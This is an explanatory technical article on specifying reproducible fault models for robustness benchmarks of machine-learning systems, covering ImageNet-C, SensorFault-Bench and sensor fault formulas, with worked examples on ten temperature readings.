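# Reproducible fault models for testing the robustness of machine-learning systems

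## What a fault model is and how robustness benchmarks use one

A fault model is a rule with stated parameters that turns clean data into perturbed data. Engineers use fault models to test how a machine-learning system handles noisy, incomplete or distorted inputs, which real sensors, cameras and networks often produce. For example, a fault model might subtract 4.5 °C from one temperature reading chosen at random, or blank out each pixel with probability 0.3. An instruction like "add some bad data" is too vague to be a fault model because nobody could reproduce the perturbation from it.

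In a robustness benchmark, the tester first trains a model, using an optimisation procedure to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. The tester then measures the model's error on clean data not used in training. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) explains that the error on the training examples is a biased guide, since a model can do well on them by memorising them. Next, the tester damages the test inputs with the fault model, runs the same trained model again and compares the two errors. The degradation is the error on the damaged data divided by the error on the clean data, and a value of 1 means the damage did not increase the error.

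In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) score forecasts from the clean and the damaged sensor histories against the same unaltered future values, so that they can attribute any change in error to the fault they injected. "Clean" only means "before injection", and the reference data may well contain errors of its own.

### Ten temperature readings

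Ten temperature readings in °C, in time order, are 20, 21, 23, 22, 20, 19, 18, 19, 21 and 22. Their mean is 20.5 and their population standard deviation (the root of the average squared distance from the mean) is 1.5.

Suppose the task is to forecast the tenth reading from the first nine. Two simple forecasters need no training. The last-value forecaster repeats the ninth reading, 21, and misses by 1. The averaging forecaster predicts the mean of all nine, 20.33, and misses by 1.67.

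The fault model picks one of the nine inputs, each with equal chance, and subtracts 4.5 °C, or three standard deviations, from it. Suppose it picks the ninth reading.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data (°C) | 20 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Perturbed data (°C) | 20 | 21 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 16.5 | 22 |

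The mask is an array of zeros and ones that marks which entries the fault affects. A fault draw is one particular mask together with any random values that go with it. The last-value forecaster was more accurate on clean data, but on this draw it gives 16.5 and misses by 5.5, a degradation of 5.5. The averaging forecaster gives 19.83 and misses by 2.17, a degradation of 1.3.

That verdict depends on where the draw placed the fault. If the fault had hit any of the first eight readings, the last-value forecast would not have changed. Its error averages 1.5 over the nine equally likely positions, while the averaging forecaster's error is 2.17 wherever the fault falls. The last-value forecaster therefore has the lower average error over all draws, even though it does worse on the draw in the table and its average degradation, also 1.5, is still the larger of the two.

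Rankings change in full-size benchmarks too. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets, and the model with the second-lowest error on clean data performed worst under the benchmark's faults. Each fault was deliberately placed in a part of the history that the forecast depends on heavily, so randomly placed faults might well change the rankings less.

### Faults, errors and failures

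The vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with computers that people must be able to rely on. A joint committee began work on the field's basic terms in 1980, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives mature definitions of them. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault that causes no error is dormant, and many errors never reach the system's output.

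In the temperature example, the fault could be a loose wire in the thermometer, the error would be the 16.5 in the stored history, and the failure would be a forecast too far off to be useful. If the wire had corrupted the third reading instead, the history would contain an error, but the last-value forecaster would not fail.

Machine-learning researchers use the word "fault" more loosely. In *Software Framework for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems*, Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues call the problem in the data itself a "data fault", so their fault model reproduces the reading of 16.5 but not the loose wire behind it. This is practical because, as Windmann and colleagues point out, different sensor technologies and physical causes can leave the same trace in a recording. One rule for a frozen reading therefore covers many causes, but it doesn't specify how often wires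 come loose.

Engineers were injecting faults into systems long before anyone injected them into training or test data. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype to check whether its fault-tolerance mechanisms worked. Engineers inject faults because a large system's failures are hard to trace to their causes and even harder to recreate. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes a setup in which an injector takes the type, location and time of each fault from a fault library while the target system does its ordinary work and a monitor tracks what happens. The library typically includes stuck-at faults, which force a permanent value onto a point in a circuit, and bit-flips, which reverse a stored binary digit. Engineers also bombarded chips with heavy ions because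 this mimics a natural phenomenon, but they could not control exactly when or where the faults would occur.

Benchmarks added a fixed set of faults that is applied to every system under comparison. Vieira and Madeira, in *A Dependability Benchmark for OLTP Application Environments* (2003), call this set the faultload. Their benchmark is for databases that process business transactions. The tester first runs the workload without artificial faults to get a baseline, then runs it again in separate slots, injecting one fault per slot and restoring the system to its starting state each time so that the damage does not accumulate. A modern robustness benchmark follows more or less the same procedure, with a trained model in place of the database and test inputs in place of the transactions.

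*Dependability Benchmarking for Computer Systems* (Kanoun, Koopman and colleagues, 2008) adds that a benchmark is essentially an agreement between the makers and buyers of systems about what to measure and how. It also describes a problem that persists: there are no comprehensive public records of real faults from which to build a faultload, and the companies with the best records have competitive reasons to keep them private.

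Nurminen and colleagues brought the method to machine learning with a software framework called dpEmu. The user describes the structure of a dataset and attaches filters, each with explicit parameters. For a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, for example, one filter adds random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, and another replaces each pixel with a missing-value marker with probability 0.3. In a trial with four object-detection models and 5,000 test photographs, the models ranked by accuracy stayed in the same order under blur, simulated rain and simulated snow. When the resolution dropped, the third-placed model overtook the two above it. The researchers call these results tentative, which seems right for a single case study, but they are a useful warning against generalising from tests with one kind of fault.

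### ImageNet-C

The standard fault suite for image classifiers comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), had already introduced the dataset. Speech researchers had shared noisy test recordings since 2000, but individual vision studies had picked their own distortions. One used impulse noise to defeat Google's image-recognition service, and another compared people with networks on blurred and noisy pictures. Researchers who choose their own distortions can pick ones that suit their model, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common dataset to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

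They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote 15 corruption algorithms:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Where possible, the corruptions also vary within a level, so that, for example, every image has its own fog cloud.

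The tester takes a classifier that was not trained on these corruptions and measures its error on clean images, then on every corruption type at every level. The two measurements can rank classifiers differently. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images and DenseNet-121 misclassified 25.6%, but DenseNet-121 did better on the corrupted images, with a summary score of 73.4 against 76.7 for ResNet-50. Lower scores are better, and an older network, AlexNet, defines 100.

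Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions, one for each group, that developers can use to check their work. To avoid the same problem in forecasting, Windmann and colleagues reserve seven fault families for training and score every model on eight others.

A benchmark suite tests robustness only to the corruptions it includes. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations. A classifier could score well on all 75 corruptions and still misclassify images taken with a tilted camera.

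### Adversarial attacks and natural shifts

An adversarial attack also changes the input, but the attacker computes the change against a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference in two formulas. Let f be a classifier, x an input and y its correct label. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions c:

E_(c∼C) [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Adversarial robustness is a worst case over small changes δ, where b limits their size:

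min_(‖δ‖<b) P( f(x + δ) = y )

In the first formula, c does not depend on f, so a tester can corrupt the data once and give the same files to every model. In the second, the search for δ uses f, so a new model generally requires a new attack.

In the ten-reading example, an attacker who can change one reading by at most 4.5 °C will always lower the ninth reading against the last-value forecaster, as in the draw in the table above. The random fault model changes that reading only one time in nine, so its average measures how well the forecaster handles random faults and gives very little information about how well it handles an attacker.

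Robustness to common perturbations does not guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks, or vice versa. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites earlier work showing that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still cut a network's instability under ordinary perturbations by about 40%.

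The line between a fault model and an adversarial attack is not perfectly sharp. Zhao and colleagues decide where to put a fault partly by hiding a stretch of the history from a reference forecaster and measuring how far its forecast moves. The fault's placement therefore depends on that reference model, but it is not tailored to each model under test. An engineer would still recognise the fault's parameters, such as its onset, duration and magnitude.

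A natural distribution shift is a change in the data caused by a change in the world, such as a new season, a replacement camera or a different group of users. Brown and colleagues recommend testing for such shifts separately from small perturbations of individual samples. Nobody controls a natural shift, which limits what a tester can learn from it. If a thermometer is moved to a sunnier wall, its readings and the values to be forecast change together, and there is no clean copy of the same hours for comparison. The tester also cannot repeat the shift at twice the strength, a limitation that Zhao and colleagues stress in benchmarks that measure how models age. A fault model lets the tester compare faulty data with a clean copy and choose the strength of the fault.

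### Three strengths of "reproducible"

A fault model can be written as x̃ = T(x; θ, r), where x is the clean data, x̃ the perturbed data, θ the stated parameters and r the random values in one draw of the fault. People who call a benchmark reproducible may mean any of three things.

To reproduce **the same distribution of faults**, the publisher states T and θ, and everyone else draws a fresh r. A second tester may find the fault on the third reading, where the last-value forecaster's error is 1 instead of 5.5. Results from single draws will differ, and only averages over many draws will converge. This forecaster's error has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.41 across draws, so an average over 100 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.14. Vieira and Madeira accept reproducibility "either on a deterministic or on a statistical basis", and say that benchmarks normally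 achieve the statistical kind in practice.

**The same fault draw.** The publisher also fixes r, either by releasing the mask and the random values or by giving the random-number generator, its version and its seed (the number that starts it). Every model is then tested on the same fault in the same place, so none can score better because it got an easier draw. The result can still depend on which draw was fixed. If everyone used the draw in the table, they would all wrongly conclude that the averaging forecaster has the lower error under this fault model.

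**The same bytes.** Two files can hold the same fault draw but contain different bytes. For example, a computer can store a reading of 16.5 as a 32-bit or a 64-bit number. Byte identity is the strictest form of reproducibility and the easiest to check, since a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) will almost certainly expose any difference. Comparing average errors usually doesn't require it. It matters when a tester has to show that two laboratories used exactly the same input, or when a model is so sensitive that a rounding difference in the last digit could change its answer.

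In dependable computing, *Reproducible Dependability Benchmarking Experiments Based on Unambiguous Benchmark Setup Descriptions* (Buchacker, Dal Cin and colleagues, 2003) already treated reproducibility as a problem of description. The thermometer rule, "Subtract three standard deviations from a random reading", shows how easily a description can be ambiguous, because it omits the formula for the standard deviation. For the ten readings, the population formula gives 1.5 and the sample formula, which divides by nine instead of ten, gives 1.58, so two careful testers could subtract 4.5 °C and 4.74 °C.

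## What a complete specification must state

Suppose a paper reports that a forecasting model withstood "10% Gaussian noise", meaning random values drawn from a normal distribution and added to its inputs. A reader repeating the test on the ten temperature readings could interpret the 10% in at least four ways. It could be a percentage of the readings' standard deviation (1.5 °C), their range (5 °C) or their mean (20.5 °C), or it could be the share of readings that receive noise.

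The choice strongly affects the last-value forecaster, whose squared error on the clean data is 1. Noise with standard deviation σ on the ninth reading increases that error by σ² on average.

| What the 10% refers to | Standard deviation of the noise | Average degradation (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| The channel's standard deviation | 0.15 °C | 1.02 |
| The channel's range | 0.5 °C | 1.25 |
| The channel's mean | 2.05 °C | 5.20 |
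| The number of readings | unstated, on one reading in ten | unknown |

Taking 10% of the mean also makes the noise depend on the temperature scale. In Fahrenheit the mean is 68.9 °F, so the noise has a standard deviation of 6.89 °F, which is 3.83 °C instead of 2.05 °C. Noise based on the standard deviation or the range of the data is the same on either scale.

Published software contains this ambiguity too. The Python package YAMLE includes corruptions for tables, modelled on ImageNet-C. According to its documentation, the Gaussian noise scales with the range of each feature, but the code multiplies the noise by each individual value. At severity level 1, where the factor is 0.1, the documented rule would give every temperature reading noise of 0.5 °C, while the code gives 1.8 °C to the reading of 18 °C and 2.3 °C to the reading of 23 °C.

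To rule out such misunderstandings, a specification needs eight fields:

- the operation: the formula that turns a clean value into a perturbed one
- the eligible channels: the sensors or columns that the fault may affect
- the distribution of the mask: the rule for choosing the affected entries
- the magnitude and its unit
- the normalising statistics: the data that supply any mean or standard deviation in the formula
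- the place in the pipeline: before or after scaling, clipping and the filling of gaps
- what stays fixed, such as the forecast target
- the random draws: the values themselves, or everything needed to regenerate them

### Operation and magnitude

A specification must state each operation's formula, not just its name. YAMLE offers both "additive" and "multiplicative" Gaussian noise. The additive version computes x + ηx, where η is random with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The multiplicative version multiplies x by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation c. These are the same operation, since x + ηx = (1 + η)x, and only the values of c differ. Additive noise at level 1 and multiplicative noise at level 2 both have c = 0.1, so they produce identically distributed data. The specification must also state how severity levels are numbered, because YAMLE adds one to the stored severity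 for images before applying it.

A magnitude without a unit is equally hard to reproduce. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes a software library for testing models against data errors. The library adds noise with a standard deviation chosen at random between 2 and 5, but the paper gives no unit. If the numbers are in the column's own unit, the thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 2 to 5 °C. If they are multiples of the column's standard deviation, the range is 3 to 7.5 °C.

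A specification must also state what each percentage is a percentage of. Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023), in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing*, cut the training data by 10% in each iteration until 10% of the original is left. This takes nine cuts if each removes 10% of the original data, but 22 if each removes 10% of what remains. The reader has to infer which is meant from the paper's mention of ten iterations, which suggests the first interpretation (ten training sets, counting the full one).

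A specification should also state the sign of each fault, although it may not affect a comparison much. In SensorFault-Bench, the forecasting benchmark of Windmann and colleagues, two faults always push readings upwards. Reversing them raised one model's degradation on wind-turbine data from 1.160 to 1.192, but only one pair of adjacent models swapped places in the degradation rankings across four datasets and seven models.

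### Channels and masks

Some faults make no sense for some channels. Windmann and colleagues do not add noise to the wind-direction column in their Beijing air-quality data, because the column holds a code for each direction and adding 0.3 to a code is meaningless.

"One reading in ten" can mean that exactly one of the ten eligible temperature readings is affected, or that each has an independent 10% chance of being affected. In the second case, 35% of draws affect no readings, 39% affect one and 26% affect two or more. The example code of Schelter and colleagues compares random numbers with the stated fraction, which suggests the second meaning.

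The chance of a fault can also depend on the data. Schelter and colleagues borrow three sampling rules from research on missing values and apply them to every type of error: the chance can be the same everywhere, depend on other columns, or depend on the affected value. Suppose the thermometer becomes noisy only above 21 °C. The fault then affects the third and fourth readings but never the ninth, so the last-value forecaster is unaffected. A specification that gave only the share of noisy readings would not show this.

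### The notation of SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues express most of these fields with a severity map, a mask and a set of remaining random values. The severity map converts a severity s between 0 and 1 into the physical or statistical parameter θ of the fault:

θ(s) = θ_min + s(θ_max − θ_min)

θ_min is the setting at which the fault has no effect, and θ_max is the strongest setting in the test. For noise, θ is the standard deviation in standardised units, from 0 to 1. For attenuation, a fault that shrinks a signal, θ is a multiplier that runs from 1 to 0.25, so a severity of 0.5 gives θ = 0.625.

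The mask M has one row per time step and one column per channel. Z holds any other random values, such as the noise itself. With X as the clean input and X̃ as the perturbed one, the noise fault is

X̃ = X + θ(s)(M ⊙ Z)

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. In the general formula x̃ = T(x; θ, r), M and Z together make up the random part r. The benchmark draws both independently of the readings, so it cannot represent a thermometer that becomes noisy only on hot days.

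Severity also controls how many channels the fault affects. For m eligible channels and a cap of one half, the number is

k(s) = 1 + ⌊s(⌈0.5m⌉ − 1)⌋ for s > 0, and k(0) = 0

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With seven channels, 0.5m is 3.5, which rounds up to 4. At s = 0.5 the formula gives 1 + ⌊1.5⌋ = 2 channels, and at s = 1 it gives 4. The tester then picks that many channels at random, each set being equally likely.

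Severity affects both the strength of the noise and the number of channels it affects, so the total variance added at each time step, k(s)θ(s)², grows faster than severity itself. With seven channels, this variance is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 at s = 0.5 and 4 × 1 = 4 at s = 1, an eightfold increase for twice the severity. The formula gives four channels only when s is exactly 1, which practically never happens when severity is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In scoring, the fault therefore affects one, two or three of the seven channels, each for a third of the severity range.

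Windmann and colleagues tested how much this rule matters by rerunning the benchmark with a constant number of affected channels. They used a seven-channel dataset from an electricity transformer and measured each model's largest degradation under any of the eight test faults. Averaged over seven models, this degradation fell by 0.038 when faults always affected two channels and rose by 0.107 when they always affected four. Each model's worst fault stayed in the same broad class (faults in values, timing or availability). A laboratory that guessed the rule wrongly would probably find the same kind of weakness but publish different scores.

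### Which data supply the standard deviation

A noise level of 0.5 standard deviations is ambiguous unless the specification states which data the standard deviation is computed from. Windmann and colleagues use the training data, which in their benchmark is the earliest 60% of each series. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, study whether explanations of a model's predictions remain stable when its inputs change. They standardise the features with training statistics but scale the noise by the standard deviation of the part of the data they perturb.

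If the first five temperature readings are training data and the last five are test data, their standard deviations are 1.17 °C and 1.47 °C. At a noise level of 0.5, scaling by the training standard deviation gives the test readings noise of 0.58 °C, while scaling by the test standard deviation gives them 0.73 °C. The test-based figure also depends on which readings are in the test set. Without the final reading of 22, the test standard deviation drops to 1.09 °C and the noise on the other four readings falls to 0.54 °C, even though those readings are unchanged.

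For sensors, it is usually better to scale noise by training statistics. Every later file then gets the same noise level in °C, and the statistics are available before the test data exist. A thermometer's electrical noise is also unlikely to grow because the weather becomes more variable. Scaling by the current data makes sense when the tester wants noise proportional to each dataset's variation.

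The two rules often give similar results on tables split at random, as in the experiments of Mikriukov and colleagues. For roughly normal data, a standard deviation estimated from n rows has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is under 2% for their largest test set (2,042 rows) but about 10% for their smallest (51 rows). The results can differ much more when a series is split by time, because the test period may fall in a different season.

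Under either rule, the same severity can correspond to physical errors of different sizes in different sensors. One standardised unit is 1.5 °C for the example thermometer but might be 0.2 °C for a thermometer in a cellar, and Windmann and colleagues caution against treating the two as the same physical fault.

### Place in the pipeline and what stays fixed

Data usually pass through several steps between the sensor and the model, and the same formula can have different effects at different steps, so a specification must state where the fault is applied. Additive noise is easy to convert, since 0.1 standardised units after scaling equals 0.15 °C before it. Multiplying by the same factor, however, can give different results before and after scaling. Windmann and colleagues apply their faults after scaling, where an attenuation factor of 0.25 pulls a reading of 23 °C towards the mean, to about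 21.1 °C. Applied to the raw reading, the same factor gives 5.75 °C.

A complete specification must state whether noise is added before or after clipping, because clipping can erase part of a fault. If the recording software cannot store anything above 23 °C and a reading is already at that limit, clipping removes any upward noise added beforehand, but upward noise added afterward reaches the model.

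The effect of a missing value depends largely on what replaces it. Mikriukov and colleagues delete entries at random, then fill the gaps with medians computed from the damaged data. Suppose the deletion removes the third and fourth of ten temperature readings, 23 and 22. The median of the remaining eight is 20, so both gaps are filled with 20, whereas the median of all ten clean readings would have been 20.5. Schelter and colleagues describe a more serious mistake from practice, in which an engineer replaced missing ages with zero and the model then treated those people as toddlers.

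A specification must also state which data the fault does not change. In forecasting, the ninth temperature reading is the target when the model forecasts from the first eight, and an input when it forecasts the tenth. If a laboratory adds noise to the whole series before cutting it into inputs and targets, the targets become noisy too. With noise of 0.75 °C, even a forecaster that predicted every true temperature exactly would have an average squared error of 0.56. Windmann and colleagues keep their targets clean by cutting the series first. They also draw new noise for each stretch of input, so a reading that appears in two overlapping stretches has different noise in each.

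The trained model usually stays fixed too, but Rahal and colleagues refit theirs each time they cut the training data, and they leave the test data unchanged. Their experiment therefore measures how much training data a model needs rather than how well it tolerates bad inputs.

Randomness can enter through steps that look unrelated to the fault. Rahal and colleagues describe their data cuts as not random, but they shuffle the records first, so the shuffle presumably determines which records each cut removes. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need the shuffled order.

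### A filled-in specification

The following specification adds noise to the temperature series, using the severity map from SensorFault-Bench. The task is again to forecast the tenth reading from the first nine.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + θ(s) × 1.5 °C × Mᵢ × Zᵢ |
| Eligible channels | Temperature, the only channel |
| Mask | Mᵢ = 1 for positions 1 to 9, and 0 for position 10 |
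| Magnitude and unit | θ(s) = s in standardised units; s = 0.5, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 °C |
| Normalising statistics | 1.5 °C, the population standard deviation of all ten clean readings |
| Place in the pipeline | On the readings in °C, before any scaling; no clipping and no filling of gaps |
| What stays fixed | The target (22 °C) and both forecasting rules |
| Random draws | Z₁ to Z₉ = 0.4, −1.2, 0.6, 0, −0.8, 1.4, −0.2, 0.2, −1, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rounded to one decimal |

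A second laboratory can now calculate the perturbed inputs, which are 20.3, 20.1, 23.45, 22, 19.4, 20.05, 17.85, 19.15 and 20.25 °C. The last-value forecaster's error rises from 1 to 1.75 °C, and the averaging forecaster's error rises from 1.67 to 1.72 °C.

Anyone reproducing the test would still have to guess about rounding. The clean readings are whole degrees, so a careful engineer might round the perturbed readings to match. The ninth reading would then become 20, and the last-value forecaster would miss by 2 instead of 1.75. The pipeline entry should therefore include "no rounding".

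The table also describes only one draw at one severity. To reproduce an average score, the second laboratory would need to know how many draws to make and how to choose the severities. Windmann and colleagues specify 10,000 test samples per dataset, drawn with replacement, with a fresh severity chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 for each sample and fault. When they instead used a distribution that favours mild faults, keeping the models and the endpoints of the scale the same, the model with the lowest error under its worst fault changed on two of the four datasets, though on one of them the margin was only about 0.001.

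## Random noise and other faults in recorded values

A value fault changes the number that a sensor records but not the time of the reading. The common types are noise, spikes, constant offsets, drift, gain errors and clipping. Each has a short formula, and most have known physical causes. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) traces the defects of eight kinds of sensor to their effects on the output. In the formulas below, xₜ is the t-th clean reading, x̃ₜ is the perturbed reading and n is the number of readings in the input.

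### Noise and spikes

Additive Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each reading:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + σzₜ

Each zₜ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so σ is the only parameter. Every sensor has some noise, and a malfunction can make it much worse. Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2010), in *Sensor Faults*, show an accelerometer whose readings scattered more widely when its supply fell below 5 volts. Balaban and colleagues use "noise" for a different fault, in which random values replace the signal (x̃ₜ = σzₜ). A model can recover part of the signal by averaging when the noise is additive, but not when random values have replaced the signal.

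Independent noise adds its variance to that of the signal but on average doesn't change the mean, while a constant offset changes only the mean. In *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise worn parts from the mean or the variance of 17 sensor signals. They added faults to the training data one sensor at a time, starting with the least important. Classifiers that used means stayed accurate until more than ten sensors were noisy, while those that used variances got worse almost at once. Offsets quickly reduced the accuracy of the classifiers that used means but didn't affect those that used variances.

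This holds only if the noise has a mean of zero. The fault-injection software that Adams and colleagues released also offers uniform noise between 0 and 1, which has a mean of 0.5 and therefore shifts the values by 0.5 on average.

A spike is a large error in a single reading:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + AMₜ

The mask Mₜ marks the affected reading, and A is the size of the spike. Some fault models give every reading an independent probability p of a spike and draw A at random. Impulse noise uses the same kind of mask but replaces the reading:

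x̃ₜ = (1 − Mₜ)xₜ + Mₜvₜ

where vₜ is usually the lowest or highest value that the device can record. In a photograph, this produces scattered black and white pixels. If a thermometer's upper limit is 60 °C, an upward impulse turns both 18 °C and 23 °C into 60 °C, whereas a spike of 10 °C turns them into 28 °C and 33 °C.

Short circuits and software can both cause spikes. Sharma and colleagues cite *Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2009) for spikes caused by communication and data-logging errors. Windmann and colleagues give the example of a system that stores an out-of-range reading as a binary code and later decodes it as an extreme value.

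### Offsets, drift, gain errors and clipping

A constant offset, or bias, adds the same amount b to every reading:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + b

Poor calibration is a common cause of inaccurate readings. Balaban and colleagues also describe a thermocouple (a temperature sensor made of two joined metals) that comes partly loose from the surface it measures. Its junction can then be colder than the surface, so the thermocouple reads too low. A resistance thermometer can read too high because the current passing through it warms it.

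Drift is an offset that changes over time. Its linear and quadratic forms are

x̃ₜ = xₜ + d(t − 1)/(n − 1)

x̃ₜ = xₜ + d[(t − 1)/(n − 1)]²

where d is the offset at the last reading. The quadratic form starts slowly and speeds up, which suits damage that accelerates. Long exposure to heat changes the composition of a thermocouple's metals and can make a resistance thermometer drift by several degrees a year.

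The difference between an offset and a drift matters more to some models than to others. If b and d are both 2.25 °C and the fault covers the first nine temperature readings, all three formulas raise the ninth reading from 21 to 23.25 °C, so the last-value forecaster makes the same forecast under each fault. The averaging forecaster gives 22.58 °C under the constant offset, 21.46 °C under linear drift and 21.13 °C under quadratic drift. A model that extrapolates trends would estimate the same slope with or without a constant offset, but would extrapolate a drift as if it were real warming.

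A gain error multiplies the signal by a factor a:

x̃ₜ = axₜ

For example, an accelerometer's crystal may come away from its base, so that less of the force reaches it and a falls below 1. The gain can also change over time. If z is a reading in standardised units, μ the channel's mean and σₓ its standard deviation, a gain error in the sensor itself becomes

z̃ = az + (a − 1)μ/σₓ

For the example thermometer, a gain of 0.9 shrinks the variation by 10% and also lowers every reading by 1.37 standardised units, or 2.05 °C. At ordinary room temperatures, most of this gain error is therefore an offset. A benchmark that multiplies standardised values by the gain omits this offset.

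Clipping happens when a signal goes beyond the range that a sensor or its electronics can represent:

x̃ₜ = min(max(xₜ, L), U)

L and U are the lower and upper limits. Soft clipping multiplies the part of the signal beyond a limit by a factor α instead of removing it. With L = 18.25 °C and U = 22.75 °C, hard clipping turns a reading of 23 °C into 22.75 °C, and soft clipping with α = 0.4 turns it into 22.85 °C.

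Some of these faults are hard to spot in a recording. Sharma and colleagues point out that a thermometer with a constant offset still shows the normal daily rise and fall, and that a calibration error can last for an entire deployment. Detecting such an error requires true values or a model of what the sensor should read.

### Converting between units of noise

Engineers often state the strength of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the variance of the signal with the variance of the noise on a logarithmic scale. The unit is the decibel (dB):

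SNR = 10 log₁₀(σₓ²/σ²) = 20 log₁₀(σₓ/σ)

To go the other way, σ = σₓ × 10^(−SNR/20). A higher ratio means less noise, and at 0 dB the noise varies as much as the signal. The example thermometer has σₓ = 1.5 °C, which gives these equivalents:

| Noise, °C | Noise, standardised units | SNR, dB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.47 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
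| 4.5 | 3 | −9.5 |

The German technical university TH OWL publishes faulty sensor recordings with signal-to-noise ratios of 10 dB and 0 dB. For the thermometer, these ratios would mean noise with standard deviations of 0.47 and 1.5 °C if signal power is the variance of the readings. Some software instead uses the average squared reading, which includes the mean. For the ten readings this is 422.5, compared with a variance of 2.25, so noise at 0 dB would have a standard deviation of 20.6 °C. The two conventions differ by 22.7 dB here. They agree only when the signal has a mean of zero, as standardised data do.

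Even in standardised data, noise of one unit has an SNR of 0 dB only on the data used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. For example, if these come from the first five temperature readings, the same noise has an SNR of 2 dB on the last five, which vary more.

A noise level given as a bare number can be more ambiguous than one given in decibels. Balaban and colleagues randomly varied the biases they injected, using "a signal-to-noise ratio of 5". For a bias of 1 °C, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C if 5 is a ratio of amplitudes, 0.45 °C if it is a ratio of powers and 0.56 °C if it means 5 dB. Adams and colleagues list noise levels from 0.25 to 2.0 without a clear unit, for sensors that measure in bar, degrees, watts and other units. They also rescale the signals to lie between 0 and 1. On the example thermometer, a level of 2.0 would be 2 °C if the noise were added before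 rescaling and 10 °C if it were added afterwards.

### Two benchmarks with different definitions

SensorFault-Bench (May 2026) and MuViS-C (September 2026) both define faults in standardised units, with a severity s from 0 to 1. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) built MuViS-C in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* to test virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors' readings. The two benchmarks' fault definitions differ considerably, although Brandt and Windmann worked on both.

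| Fault | SensorFault-Bench | MuViS-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation s | standard deviation 3s |
| Constant offset | "Drift": adds 0.75s | "Bias": adds 3s |
| Linear drift | training only; reaches s | reaches 3s |
| Non-linear drift | training only; linear and quadratic parts of up to 0.5s each | quadratic; reaches 3s |
| Constant gain | "Attenuation": factor 1 − 0.75s; a gain of 1 + s in training only | "Scaling": factor 1 + 2s |
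| Growing gain | training only; factor reaches 1 + s | factor reaches 1 + 2s |
| Spikes | one per affected channel, of size 7.5s | probability 0.3s per reading; size random between −3 and 3 |
| Hard clipping | training only; limits ±(3 − 2s) | limits ±3(1 − s) |
| Affected channels | from one to half of the eligible channels | one at a time |

At s = 0.5, SensorFault-Bench adds noise of 0.75 °C to the ten-reading series, and MuViS-C adds 2.25 °C. The last-value forecaster's average squared error on the tenth reading rises from 1 to 1.56 under SensorFault-Bench and to 6.06 under MuViS-C. Saying that a model "withstood noise at severity 0.5" is therefore meaningless without the name of the benchmark.

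"Drift" means a constant offset in SensorFault-Bench and a ramp in MuViS-C. Most engineers would expect a ramp, and Balaban and colleagues define drift as an offset that varies over time. SensorFault-Bench's usage still makes some sense for slow drift. If a thermometer drifts by 3 °C a year, its error changes by only about 0.03 °C during the benchmark's 96-hour input, so it is nearly constant. This reasoning doesn't apply to a sensor that fails within hours.

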